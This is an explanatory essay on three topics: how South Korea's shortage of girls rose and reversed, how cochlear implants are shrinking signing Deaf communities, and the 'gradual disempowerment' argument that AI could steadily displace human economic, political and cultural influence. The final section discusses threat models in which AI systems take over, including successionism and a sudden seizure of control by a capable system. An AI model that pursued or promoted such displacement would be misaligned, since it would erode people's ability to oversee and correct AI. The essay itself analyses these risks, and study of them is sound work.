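The demographer Christophe Guilmoto named three conditions for a shortage of girls. Parents must want sons strongly enough to act on it, families must be small, and couples must be able to learn the sex of a fetus and obtain an abortion. *Old Habits Die Hard?* (Yoo, Hayford and Agadjanian, 2016) applies these conditions to South Korea.

In traditional Korean families, the eldest son became the head and land passed down the male line. Sons supported their parents in old age and carried out the rites for dead ancestors, while a daughter joined her husband's family. The sociologist Monica Das Gupta (2021), in *Son preference and “missing girls” in Asia*, argues that this last rule mattered most. Many societies mildly preferred sons, but selection against girls appeared only where a married daughter could do little for her own parents.

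Smaller families made it more likely that a couple would have no son. South Korean women had about six children each in the early 1960s and about two by the early 1980s. The chance of having no son is a little over 1% with six children and 24% with two. Couples who wanted both a small family and a son now had a good chance of not getting both.

Fetal scans that could reveal sex arrived in the early 1980s. Abortion was illegal, but officials rarely enforced the law because the government wanted people to have fewer children. The government therefore helped create two of the three conditions, although it did not want fewer girls.

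Japan also favoured sons but never had a skewed ratio. Yoo and colleagues argue that this is because Japanese families had become small before the scans existed, but that doesn't explain why couples didn't start selecting for sons once they could. Das Gupta's account explains this better, because a Japanese daughter without brothers could inherit and look after her parents.

South Korean couples mostly accepted a first child of either sex and selected for sons later, when they had daughters and did not want many more children. The sex ratio among first-born children stayed mostly normal. Among third and later children, it reached 209.7 boys per 100 girls in 1993, according to Song, in *'Preference for Sons' is a Thing of the Past*. For fourth children alone, it came close to 250, according to *The world this wiki*, which summarises a briefing in The Economist.

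### Counting the births that did not happen

The number of boys shows how many girls to expect. If R boys are born for every 100 girls, and the natural ratio is 105, then R boys should come with R ÷ 105 × 100 girls. Only 100 were born, so:

share of expected girls not born = 1 − 105 ÷ R

For 1990, this formula gives 9.9% with the official ratio of 116.5. The Economist's *The stunning decline of the preference for having boys* (2025) uses 115.7, which gives 9.2%. The same formula shows that the selection was concentrated among younger siblings.

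| Year | Boys per 100 girls, all births | Boys per 100 girls, third and later births | Expected girls not born, third and later births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 115.3 | 209.7 | 50% |
| 2000 | 110.1 | 143.6 | 27% |
| 2010 | 106.9 | 110.9 | 5% |
| 2020 | 104.9 | 106.7 | 2% |

The economist Hyunkuk Cho (2025), in *The Estimation of the Number of Aborted Girls in South Korea*, applied this method to every year from 1981 to 2010, using a natural ratio of 106 boys per 100 girls. In 1990, 349,617 boys were born, so he expected 329,827 girls. Only 300,121 were born, so 29,706, or 9% of the expected number, were missing. He estimated that about 340,000 girls were missing over the 30 years, more than 60% of them between 1988 and 1996.

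The total depends heavily on the assumed natural ratio. It rises to about 430,000 with a ratio of 105 and falls to about 250,000 with 107, because even a small change in the ratio applies to almost nine million female births. Cho considered other causes of a high ratio, such as hepatitis B in mothers, but those should affect first children as much as later ones.

Cho estimated how many abortions took place because the fetus was female. The effect on the population was probably smaller. Many couples who ended such a pregnancy tried again and had a son, which meant one girl fewer and one boy more than if they had kept the first pregnancy and had no more children. If the 649,738 babies born in 1990 had included 106 boys for every 100 girls, about 15,300 more of them would have been girls, roughly half of Cho's figure for that year.

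### A weaker wish for sons

The wish for sons was already weakening while the sex ratio climbed. In a 1985 national survey, 48% of women said they must have a son, according to Das Gupta. That figure fell to about 40% in 1991 and 10% in 2006, according to *South Korea logged lowest gender ratio at birth last year* (Yoon, 2023). The sex ratio rose from 109.4 in 1985 to 112.4 in 1991, with a peak in between. The peak was partly due to the zodiac, because people considered 1990, a Year of the White Horse, unlucky for the birth of a girl.

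*The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea* (Chung and Das Gupta, 2007) uses the spread of scans to explain why the ratio of boys to girls at birth rose while son preference was falling. Suppose half of all couples insist on a son, but only a tenth of those can get a scan. Then 5% of all couples can select for sons. If the share who insist falls to 40% but half of them can get a scan, 20% of all couples can select. From the mid-1990s nearly everyone who wanted a scan could get one, so the ratio began to fall as son preference declined.

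A milder preference for sons lasted longer. Yoo and colleagues report that 40.5% of married women in 2012 still said a son was necessary or at least better to have, down from 69.2% in 1991, although the sex ratio at birth was normal by then. Couples who would only like a son apparently do not end a pregnancy to get one, so the ratio can recover well before people want sons and daughters equally.

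### Did the ban work?

In November 1987, parliament banned doctors from telling parents the sex of a fetus. The ratio was 108.8 that year, 113.2 the next and above 115 in both 1993 and 1994. This rise alone does not prove that the ban failed, because the ratio might have risen further without it, and the authorities may have needed time to make doctors obey it.

Yoo and colleagues found a better test of whether couples still insisted on sons. If the ban had stopped selection but couples were just as insistent, they would have gone back to the older method of having children until a boy arrived and then stopping. That method leaves the overall sex ratio normal, because each new baby still has about a 51% chance of being a boy, but it makes the youngest child in a family much more likely to be one. Among women who wanted no more children, the sex ratio of the last child fell from 159.2 boys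 per 100 girls in 1991 to 107.1 in 2012.

Women's plans changed too. In 1991, 29.7% of women with two daughters wanted another child, against 3.4% of women with two sons. By 2012 the figures were 5.6% and 3.2%. The cost of raising children may explain some of this drop, since a couple who still wanted a son might not be able to afford a third child. But if cost were the main reason, more couples would have selected for sons at the first or second birth, and the overall ratio of boys to girls at birth would have risen.

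The later history of the ban supports the same conclusion. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on the Prohibition of Revealing the Sex of a Fetus* (2008) began with complaints from a father whose doctor had refused to tell him the sex and an obstetrician whose licence had been suspended for disclosing it. The court accepted the aim of preventing sex-selective abortion but held that a ban lasting the whole pregnancy went too far. Parliament then allowed disclosure from 32 weeks. In February 2024 the court struck down the remaining ban by six votes to three, finding it an inappropriate way to protect fetal life, according to Asia Economy's *Constitutional Court Rules Medical Law Unconstitutional for Prohibiting Fetal Gender Disclosure*. Asia Economy's *Pink?* reported that parliament deleted the rule that December, with 280 votes in favour and six abstentions.

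Abortion has also become easier to obtain legally. The court ruled the general ban unconstitutional in 2019 and gave parliament until the end of 2020 to amend the law. Parliament has still not done so, but abortion is no longer a crime, according to Amnesty International. The sex ratio was 105.1 in 2021 and 104.7 in 2022. Families are also far smaller than in 1990. The fertility rate was 0.8 children per woman in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). Of Guilmoto's three conditions, only the strong preference for sons has disappeared.

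### Why parents stopped needing a son

Why the preference for sons weakened is less clear. Chung and Das Gupta compared surveys from 1991 and 2003 and found that 73% of the decline came from changes in opinion among women with the same schooling who lived in the same kind of place. Educated women and women in cities were less likely to insist on a son, and growth in these groups accounted for the other 27%. The share of young women going to college, for example, rose from 22.5% in 1980 to 65.4% in 2000.

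Das Gupta attributes the 73% to social norms that "snowballed" through the country. This is plausible, but the figure includes the effect of anything that changed for everybody at once, such as new laws, pensions and television campaigns. It shows that a woman's own degree was not the main cause, though it doesn't distinguish a change in norms from a change in national policy. Yoo and colleagues used data up to 2012 and also accounted for both spouses' jobs, and they too found that individual circumstances did not explain the decline.

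There is less evidence that women's pay contributed to the decline. Yoo and colleagues cite research that links the decline to women's earnings rising relative to men's, but that research uses national totals, and many other things rose at the same time. The share of women in the labour force stayed at around 50% for two decades while the insistence on sons collapsed.

Pensions and city life changed what parents needed from their children. The government began building national health insurance and pensions in 1977, and workers with wages could save for themselves. In a city, a daughter could live near her parents as easily as a son could. Das Gupta cites Ebenstein and Leung's research on rural pensions in China as a sign that such schemes reduce sex selection somewhat. That evidence is more direct than any from South Korea, where pensions, cities and schools all grew in the same years and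 their effects are hard to separate.

Family law mostly followed the change. Under the *hoju* system, every family had a legal head, and the eldest son came first in line to succeed him. Women's organisations campaigned against this system for decades. Parliament weakened it in 1990 and abolished it in 2005, when the sex ratio had already fallen to 107.8. According to Chung and Das Gupta, industry and city life were undermining the preference for sons even while public policy was still meant to uphold the patriarchal family. But the 1990 reform came before the ratio fell, so it may have helped to lower it.

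The remaining explanation, that the shortage corrected itself by making women more valued, cannot be the main one because the sex ratio at birth recovered too early. Girls born in 1990 were only 17 when the ratio returned to the normal range in 2007, and few of their generation were looking for husbands. Parents might have foreseen the shortage, but this gave them little reason to have a daughter if her husband's family would get the benefit.

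A shortage of women can also make women's lives worse. *Cultural and Social Bias Leading to Prenatal Sex Selection* (Chakravarty, Dabla and colleagues, 2022) reports that in parts of the Indian states of Haryana and Punjab, men who can't find a wife locally bring in brides from other states and often exploit them. The Economist cites a study of six Asian countries which found that skewed sex ratios led to more rape in all six. When there are fewer women, men may want wives more without giving women's own interests any more weight.

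### China and India

Chung and Das Gupta predicted in 2007 that the ratio of boys to girls might start falling in China and India before they became as developed as South Korea, because both governments were actively promoting the value of girls. The prediction has been partly right so far. The Economist reports that China's ratio fell from 117.8 boys per 100 girls in 2006 to 109.8 in 2024, and India's from 109.6 in 2010 to 106.8.

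China's own national statistics bureau, however, put the ratio at 108.3 for 2021 and 111.7 for 2024, according to 南风窗's *“女孩也很好”，但新生男孩越来越多* (2026), a Chinese magazine article on the surplus of newborn boys. Jiang Quanbao, a population researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, told the magazine that about 4.5% of female fetuses are aborted because of their sex. He used the same calculation as above, with a natural ratio of 106 and an observed ratio of 111. In the 2020 census the ratio was 132.9 among third children. It was also high among first children, at 113.2, probably because many couples expected to have only one child.

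China forbids sex tests without a medical reason, but couples find ways around the ban. In December 2025, customs officers broke up a ring that had smuggled blood samples from more than 100,000 pregnant women out of the country for testing. Its customers came from 23 provinces. According to Jiang, a common attitude among parents is that girls are fine, but a family should have at least one boy.

India banned prenatal sex tests in 1994, but the ratio of boys to girls stayed high for many years. *"Unmatched" From Skewed Births to a Structural Surplus of Grooms* (2026) reports that sex selection intensified in several regions as couples had fewer children. More recently, NDTV's *India Sees Rise In Girl Births In Areas Where Preference For Sons* (2026) reported that gains in girl births were clearest among second and later children, where parents had selected most. But in June 2026, India's Supreme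 Court found that sex selection continues and called for strict enforcement of the law (Shrivastava, *'Patriarchal Preference For Male Child Continues'*, 2026).

The Economist estimates that 1.6 million girls were missing worldwide among babies born in 2000, and about 200,000 among those born in 2025. The Tribune's *Global shift towards girls increasing, in India son preference persists* quotes the magazine's estimate for 2000 as 1.7 million excess male births. Some of the fall is due to China, where total births have more than halved since 2000, but that cannot account for a drop of almost 90%.

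### A group that kept its power

Even in the worst year, 46% of South Korean newborns were girls, and women were half of all adults. Throughout the shortage, women voted, earned money, brought court cases and campaigned. They gained a law on equal employment in 1987 and quotas for women in politics in 2000. Their standing was rising in some ways while couples ended tens of thousands of pregnancies because the fetus was female. People with Down syndrome have never had this kind of power, and it is uncertain whether humans would keep it against AI.

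Many of the people who chose sons over daughters were women themselves. They often had little freedom, because husbands and in-laws pressed them for a son and some marriages ended for lack of one. Das Gupta calls bans on sex testing cruel because they add to the pressure these women already face at home. When that pressure eased, the women had no separate interest in keeping the number of girls down. Other people also had little to gain from it once parents could live on savings and a pension.

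The reversal therefore didn't require parents to put women's interests ahead of their own. What parents wanted from a child changed, and daughters came to meet those wants at least as well as sons. Yoon reports that in a 2021 Hankook Research survey, 57% of respondents said they needed at least one daughter and 32% said they needed at least one son. Part of the reason is that people expect daughters to be better at caring for old parents. *Correlates of Contemporary Gender Preference for Children in South Korea* describes Chun and Das Gupta's argument that this expectation and continued inequality at work both contribute to the new preference. In 2009, women in South Korean couples with a child under 18 spent almost five hours a day on housework and family care, while men spent less than two.

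## Cochlear implants and the future of signing Deaf communities

Signing Deaf communities can shrink even if no parent chooses which child to have, because fewer deaf children learn to sign. Many deaf children in rich countries now receive a cochlear implant in their first years. A surgeon places this device in the inner ear, where it sends sound to the hearing nerve as electrical signals. It can give a deaf child useful, though not ordinary, hearing, and most children who have one grow up speaking.

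### Being deaf and being Deaf

Writers often use "deaf" for the hearing condition and "Deaf" for people who belong to a community with its own sign language. *Going, going, but not gone*, by the anthropologist van Steenwyk, gives estimates of 20,000 deaf people in Australia and 7,000 members of the Deaf community, including some hearing people who sign fluently. Members tend to see themselves as a language minority rather than as disabled people. Their language, Auslan (Australian Sign Language), has its own grammar and is not a signed form of English.

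Most language minorities pass their language from parents to children. But only about 5% of deaf children have deaf parents, according to *Assessing the Vitality of New Zealand Sign Language* (McKee, 2017). The others have mostly learned to sign from deaf classmates, or later from adults at Deaf clubs. One man told van Steenwyk that life started for him at a club in Sydney, which he first visited at 16.

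The community's future therefore depends on hearing parents, most of whom don't sign. They have to choose early, because children learn a first language most easily in their first years. New Zealand offers free implants to deaf children under six, and parents there told McKee that professionals often advised them to stop signing after the operation.

### Johnston's forecast

In 2004 the linguist Trevor Johnston, who grew up with signing deaf parents, forecast a rapid fall in the number of deaf people who use Auslan. His *W(h)ither the deaf community?*, republished in a second journal in 2006, combined enrolments in schools for deaf children with census data and newborn hearing tests. These data indicated that fewer children had severe or profound deafness than people had assumed. According to van Steenwyk, Johnston forecast that the community could disappear within half a lifetime.

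He estimated that the number of deaf Auslan users peaked at about 6,500 in the early 1980s and declined from the mid-1990s. According to Johnston and Schembri's *Issues in the Creation of a Digital Archive of a Signed Language*, the great majority were over 40, and no more than 600 had learned Auslan at home from deaf parents.

Some of the causes he named reduce the number of deaf children. Rubella during pregnancy can deafen the fetus, and vaccination now prevents most such cases. Genetic testing of embryos could lower the number further. Implants and mainstream schooling don't change the number of deaf children, but they make those children less likely to sign. A deaf child in a mainstream school is often the only deaf student there.

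Hyde, Power and Lloyd (2006), in *Comments on 'W(h)ither the deaf community?'*, agreed that fewer children were being born deaf and that the decline would probably continue. They doubted it would be as fast as Johnston feared or would end a lively signing community. Other commentators pointed out that sign languages had survived worse. In 1880 a congress of educators in Milan, all but one of them hearing, declared speech the better method of teaching, and schools across Europe then banned signing from their classrooms. But those schools still kept deaf children together, so the children could sign to one another when no teacher was looking, whereas mainstream schooling separates them.

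### What later counts show

The Australian census seems to refute Johnston. It recorded 5,306 people using Auslan at home in 2001 and 16,242 in 2021, according to Deaf Connect's *Auslan User Statistics*. Language on the Move attributes part of the increase to the 2021 form, which named Auslan as its example of another language. Many users had not known before that they could enter it. But the count had already risen to about 10,100 by 2016, before the form changed.

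The census also counts hearing people who use Auslan, such as the children of Deaf adults. Auslan Signbank's *The deaf community* estimates that including hearing users would more than double the figure of 6,500 deaf signers. The number of deaf signers could therefore be stable, or even falling, despite a total of 16,242. In *Census 2026 write Auslan*, Deaf Australia hoped for 20,000 or even 30,000 in the August 2026 census, but a higher total would not show whether the number of deaf signers had grown.

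New Zealand is a better test because McKee could separate the figures by age. The number of people able to hold an everyday conversation in New Zealand Sign Language fell from 27,285 in 2001 to 20,235 in 2013, even though parliament made it an official language in 2006. The drop was 44% among children under 15 and only 6% among people over 64. Likely causes include implants and cuts to the adult evening classes that had taught hearing people to sign. The total partly recovered in later censuses, to about 23,000 in 2018 and just under 25,000 in 2023, but it too mixes deaf and hearing users.

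School records show more directly how deaf children communicate. In 2014, of the 875 deaf children recorded in New Zealand's mainstream schools, 715 used only spoken English, 100 combined speech with signs, and 60 mainly used New Zealand Sign Language. Only 36 pupils nationwide lived with deaf schoolmates.

*Deafness in Australia* (Kleiner, 2021) gives an implant rate of 80% among Australian children who are deaf or hard of hearing. The figure dates from 2005 and probably covers only children with severe or profound deafness, because surgeons rarely gave implants to children with milder hearing loss.

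Some children return to signing later. McKee interviewed ten members of a deaf youth group, aged 17 to 22. Six had used signs before school but stopped after they got an implant and entered a mainstream primary school. They took up signing again as teenagers, mainly because they wanted deaf friends. This supports Hyde and colleagues, because a count of schoolchildren will miss some future signers.

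But the teenagers needed a group to return to. In McKee's survey of parents, 49% agreed that their deaf child was likely to sign later in life, but only 25% had a child who signed at the time. Many parents were relying on other people to keep the language going, much as the Ithaca commuters assumed the train would still be there in a snowstorm.

### How departures feed on each other

Suppose ten deaf children attend a signing class and their parents differ in how small a class they would accept. One family would stay even if their child were alone, the next wants at least two children, the next three, and so on, up to a family that wants all ten. With ten children, everyone stays. If the family that would accept a class of one moves to another city, nine children are left, so the family that wants ten leaves too. That leaves eight, so the family that wants nine goes next. This continues until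 the class is empty, although the other nine families would have been happy to keep it as it was.

Similar thresholds apply to interpreters, who need enough work to stay in the job, and to signers looking for a partner who signs. In New Zealand, even deaf parents of deaf children tend to choose mainstream schools, partly because they have no other local option. This separates the children who sign best from the others. After the 2013 census, the father of a deaf seven-year-old told a newspaper that sign language was "probably not really a living language". McKee notes that he had decided against it years earlier, so the census figures did not cause his choice. But other parents read the article.

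Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, put this mechanism into an equation. A population speaks two languages, and people move towards the one with more speakers and higher status:

change in x = c × [(1 − x) × xᵃ × s − x × (1 − x)ᵃ × (1 − s)]

Here x is the share of people who use the first language, and s is its status on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the opportunities it offers compared with the other language. The exponent a measures how strongly people prefer the more common language, and c sets the speed of change. The first product is the rate at which people join the language, and the second is the rate at which they leave it. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to 42 regions where languages such as Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Quechua were in decline, and found that a was about 1.31 nearly everywhere. In this model, one of the two languages dies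 out whenever a is above 1.

Which one dies depends on a threshold, the share at which joiners and leavers balance. With a at 1.31, it changes steeply with status:

| Status of the language | Share of people it needs in order to grow |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21% |
| 0.55 | 34% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 66% |
| 0.40 | 79% |

In an invented example, 60% of a population born deaf signs. Speech is hard for them to follow, so signing has a status of 0.55. At that status, signing grows if more than 34% of the population signs, so it grows here. Then implants make speech more useful, and the status of signing drops to 0.45. The threshold rises to 66%, and the same community starts to shrink. The decline is slow at first, but it reinforces itself, and by the time the share has fallen to 40%, it is more than four times as fast.

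The equation assumes that everyone uses only one language and mixes evenly with everyone else. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017) reviews versions without these assumptions. If people can be bilingual and mastering both languages is easy enough, both may survive. A minority language can also survive when its speakers live close together, but die out when the same number are scattered. Schools for deaf children brought signers together in this way.

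The equation also leaves out births. Hearing parents will keep having deaf children, and deaf children can create a language if they meet, as they did in Nicaragua after the government began bringing them together in schools in the late 1970s. But a new sign language in Australia would not be Auslan, and nobody could teach Auslan once its last users had died. Similarly, if people stopped using a skill because they relied on AI, there could eventually be nobody left to teach it.

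### Legal recognition and hearing learners

Abrams and Strogatz suggest that governments can save a language by raising its status, as Quebec did for French. Several governments have tried this with sign languages. Australia recognised Auslan as a community language in 1987, and Britain passed a law on British Sign Language in 2022. About half of the 254 people McKee surveyed in New Zealand's signing community thought official status had made a difference, and half of those saw better attitudes but no better access.

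More hearing people are also learning to sign. According to The City Journal, 31,355 pupils were studying Auslan in Victoria's government schools in 2020, almost five times Johnston's estimate of the total number of deaf users. Most will probably never be fluent, but a few may become interpreters, and others may be able to chat with a deaf colleague. In New Zealand, 80% of McKee's respondents knew fewer than ten hearing people who could hold a decent conversation in sign.

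McKee argues that hearing signers help sustain a sign language, but that it will remain someone's main language only if there are enough deaf people. Auslan could therefore gain users and prestige while the community that created it loses members.

### Gene therapy in 2026

On 23 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first gene therapy for inherited deafness, according to *WTAS* (2026), a press release from the US health department. The treatment, Otarmeni, uses harmless viruses to carry a working copy of the OTOF gene into the ear. The University of Washington's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss* reports that 80% of participants in the trial behind the approval reached the target level of hearing, and that with longer follow-up 42% had normal hearing, including for whispers. By August a hospital in Milwaukee had treated two children,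 the first in the country to receive the therapy outside a trial.

OTOF deafness affects about 50 newborns a year in the United States, roughly one in 70,000. Many of them would otherwise have had implants, so this drug alone will hardly change how many children learn to sign. A treatment for deafness caused by the GJB2 gene would matter far more, because GJB2 deafness is the most common inherited form in many countries. The French company Sensorion gave up its own OTOF therapy in June 2026, citing competition (Jensen, 2026, *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*). In September it won approval in France for a first trial of a GJB2 therapy, and it plans to treat the first patients in early 2027 (The Hearing Review, 2026, *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial*).

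### May hearing parents choose speech?

Some Deaf people have accused doctors who give children implants of cultural genocide. "Genocide" suggests an intent to destroy, which few parents or surgeons have. The psychologist Harlan Lane argued more carefully that Deaf people resemble an ethnic group, and that a majority should not run medical programmes that would greatly reduce a minority, even with kind motives. Nearly all the people who choose implants for children, and the officials who pay for them, are hearing. A man who had grown up without signing told van Steenwyk that he felt "ripped off" because hearing people "made a decision on my behalf". Implants can also seem to carry the demeaning message that Crowter heard in British abortion law.

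The bioethicist Dena Davis replied to Lane in 1997 that a physical trait does not make anyone a member of a culture. A deaf baby with hearing parents has not joined the Deaf community, so the community has no claim on the child. Parents everywhere raise children in their own language, and hearing brings a child many practical benefits. *Considering parental hearing status as a social determinant of deaf population health* (Hall, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes "dinner table syndrome", in which deaf people sit through family conversations they can't follow. Parents who want to spare a child this have a good reason to choose an implant, though they could also learn to sign.

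Rubella vaccination has also shrunk Deaf communities, and hardly anyone thinks it wrong, so a smaller community is not enough to condemn implants. Critics have a stronger case against the way parents come to choose them. *Some ethical dimensions of cochlear implantation for deaf children and their families* (Hyde and Power, 2006) found that parents of newly diagnosed deaf children did not learn about all the possibilities, including a "Deaf life". British mothers of children with Down syndrome also complained of one-sided information.

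An implant doesn't rule out signing. In McKee's survey, 77% of respondents thought that children with implants should be able to use both sign and speech. Many deaf children fall behind in spoken language despite early help, so learning to sign also protects a child whose implant works badly. Some professionals fear that signing takes time from listening practice, and hearing parents have to learn a new language while caring for a small child. But a government could teach sign language to families at home, as New Zealand has begun to do, and place deaf children together in the same schools. Much of the decline in signing seems to come from professional advice and school policy, and governments could change both without taking implants away from families.

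Deaf people may have too little power to bring such changes about. In 1993 a charity's all-hearing board closed the Stanmore Deaf Club in Sydney, and one former member said the board should have included Deaf people in the discussions. Deaf Australia did later persuade the census authorities to name Auslan on the form. In New Zealand, however, official recognition has given the community more work. A small group advises ministries, teaches courses and runs the national sign language week, and McKee found that its members worried about exhaustion and about who would succeed them.

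## The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025. They are concerned about AI slowly replacing people as companies, governments and private individuals each use it wherever it does a job better or more cheaply. Most earlier warnings about AI concerned a sudden event, such as a very capable system seizing control or a terrorist using AI to make a weapon.

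In the gradual disempowerment argument, humans are disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. People often let doctors and civil servants make decisions for them, but can still change the rules or choose someone else.

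Other researchers had already described parts of this process. In "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), Paul Christiano warned that AI would be best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and that people would slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they really care about. Andrew Critch (2021) imagined automated companies that trade mainly with one another and keep growing until they use up resources people need to live, with no single company to blame. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Dan Hendrycks compared competition between companies and between armies to natural selection, arguing that the AI systems that spread will be those that gain the most influence. Kulveit and colleagues add an account of why societies have served people fairly well until now.

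### Six claims

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. One is what people do deliberately, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is the systems' need for human work and thought.
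3. If these systems need people less, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, humans become disempowered, possibly to the point where they can't secure the basic means of survival.

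The second claim distinguishes explicit from implicit alignment. Alignment is explicit when a government builds a hospital because voters demanded it, and implicit when it builds one because healthy workers pay more tax. In the second case, the government might build the hospital even if it cared nothing for its voters. Companies need people as both workers and customers. In the United States, wages and benefits make up more than half of national income, and household spending is about two-thirds of the economy.

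Kulveit and colleagues say that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence". The closest examples to such an absence are countries that depend on revenue from oil or minerals. Their governments can raise money without an educated or contented population, and many are less accountable to their citizens than governments that depend on taxing wages. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. Explicit alignment can therefore survive when a state needs its people's taxes less, at least if that alignment was already strong.

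A reader of Kulveit's later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, raised a harder problem for the second claim. Modern economies support many people who produce nothing that the market values, such as pensioners with no savings and, in Denmark, people with Down syndrome. Another reader answered that workers care about their relatives, so a system that needs the workers has to support their relatives too. This would explain why people who don't work are safe today, but it gives little reason to expect them to stay safe if nobody's work is needed.

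### Four pressures to replace people

Kulveit and colleagues identify four reasons why organisations would keep handing work to AI even if many people in them had doubts.

The first is competition. A firm that keeps its human staff after a rival switches to cheaper AI has to charge more or earn less. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Governments face the same pressure from other governments, above all in war, where a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't.

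AI is also easier to scale than human labor. Raising and training a surgeon or an engineer takes decades, and each one eventually retires. A company that has trained one capable AI system can run as many copies as its computers can handle.

Gaps in regulation make the switch easier still, because lawmakers move more slowly than the technology. Most employment law also assumes that workers are human, so an employer may owe payroll tax, sick pay and a minimum wage for a person but none of these for a program. This makes people relatively more expensive.

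The last pressure comes from expectations. If students think that AI will do most accounting in ten years, fewer of them will study it, and firms that think so will train fewer juniors. The resulting shortage of good accountants gives firms another reason to use AI, even if it turns out to be less capable than expected.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with other people who have AI assistants, and only later with AI that works alone. The early steps may therefore not look like replacement, because hiring a person who has an AI assistant is an ordinary business decision.

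Economists have long answered fears of this kind by pointing out that machines have been taking over jobs for centuries and people have found new ones, so it is a fallacy to assume that the amount of work is fixed. But people got the new jobs because no machine could do them, so this reply doesn't apply to a technology that can learn new jobs as quickly as people can.

### Ten firms and a thousand workers

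Competition can produce a result that none of the competitors wants, as a hypothetical example shows. Ten firms each employ 100 people at $50,000 a year, for a wage bill of $5 million each. The workers spend all their wages on the ten firms' products, divided equally among the firms. AI could do the same work for $2 million a year per firm, but the AI supplier spends none of its income on the ten firms' products. Workers who lose their jobs don't find new ones.

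A firm that replaces its staff saves $3 million. Its former workers stop buying, which costs the ten firms $5 million in sales, but only a tenth of that loss falls on the firm that dismissed them. That firm ends up $2.5 million better off, and each of the other nine loses $500,000.

| Firms that have replaced their staff | Change in yearly profit, firms that have replaced | Change in yearly profit, firms that have not | Workers' total income |
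|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | $50 million |
| 1 | +$2.5 million | −$0.5 million | $45 million |
| 5 | +$0.5 million | −$2.5 million | $25 million |
| 10 | −$2 million | – | 0 |

A firm that still has its staff gains $2.5 million by replacing them, whatever the other firms do. But once all ten firms have replaced their staff, each earns $2 million less than at the start. The workers also lose influence. A general strike would have stopped all ten firms at the start, but would stop only five once half have switched, and none once all have.

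The AI supplier can replace the customers the firms lost. If it spends its $20 million on the ten firms' products, each firm gains $2 million in sales, and profits return to their original level. The firms now make what the AI supplier wants, perhaps computer chips and electricity, and they have no financial reason to bring the workers back.

The ten firms could agree to keep their staff, but each would profit by breaking the agreement. A law that bound all of them would work better. But if foreign competitors did not have to follow it, the country would face the same choice each firm had faced.

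### Could people live on capital?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, objects to the economic part of the argument because people own the firms. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to owners of capital, who would still be human, and AI could invest their money as skilfully as anyone else's. If AI systems did earn wages, copying them would push those wages down towards the cost of the computers they run on. They could then save little, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson accepts that wealth would end up with a small number of extremely rich people, but that is a different outcome from the disempowerment of all humans.

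He also suggests a way to protect everyone else. The state could tax AI, give each citizen some capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a yearly vote in parliament.

Kulveit answered in the comments on Davidson's notes that this puts a heavier burden on the state, because property is worth something only as long as the state enforces property rights. Another defender of the argument added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Investing is also difficult in a fast-changing economy. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three leading AI developers. A critic replied that AI systems would face the same restriction. This seems right, so unequal access to investments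 explains why some humans would get far ahead of others, but not why AI would get ahead of humans.

Much depends on whether owners keep control of what they own. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name. Kulveit pointed out that medieval kings could spend such revenue largely as they liked, but the present king can't. Similarly, a person's AI might collect a large income in her name while she has little say in how it is earned or used.

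### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, one of which is relative disempowerment. Suppose humans receive all of an economy's income, 100 units a year. The economy then grows to 1,000 units, and AI-run organisations come to control 80% of it. Humans now receive 200 units, twice as much as before, but producers mostly serve the AI-run organisations. People could enjoy the extra income for a long time without noticing that they had lost the power to change anything.

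If the human share fell to 5%, people would have 50 units, half of what they started with, and would have to compete with machines for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer secure what they need. Kulveit and colleagues think it could lead to human extinction, because providing well for billions of people takes a lot of the world's resources.

Davidson replies that such a rich economy could keep everyone alive cheaply, provided that people limited how many children they had. Duvenaud doubts that cost would be the only consideration. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he imagined a society that could use one human's resources to simulate perhaps millions of virtual beings, which many would find more sympathetic and morally better. Keeping a "legacy human" alive might then seem irresponsible. His scenario requires a large change in values as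 well as a loss of income, so the argument also has to cover culture.

### When ideas no longer need people

Until now, an idea could spread only through human minds. A custom that ruined everyone who adopted it tended to die out with them, although many harmful customs survived because they ruined only some. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit will weaken once AI systems produce, select and pass on much of culture. Ideas could then spread among machines even if they were bad for people. One such idea might be successionism, the belief that humans should make way for AI. Davidson considers this point about culture one of the best in the argument.

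He still expects people to keep control of culture if they keep their money. AI may write most of what people read, but people will choose what to buy. Those who choose badly will do visibly worse, and people will imitate those who do better. Kulveit answers that this treats people's wishes as fixed, when they come largely from culture. His example is anonymous accounts on the social network X, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money. He thinks these accounts influence American political debate and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people running them.

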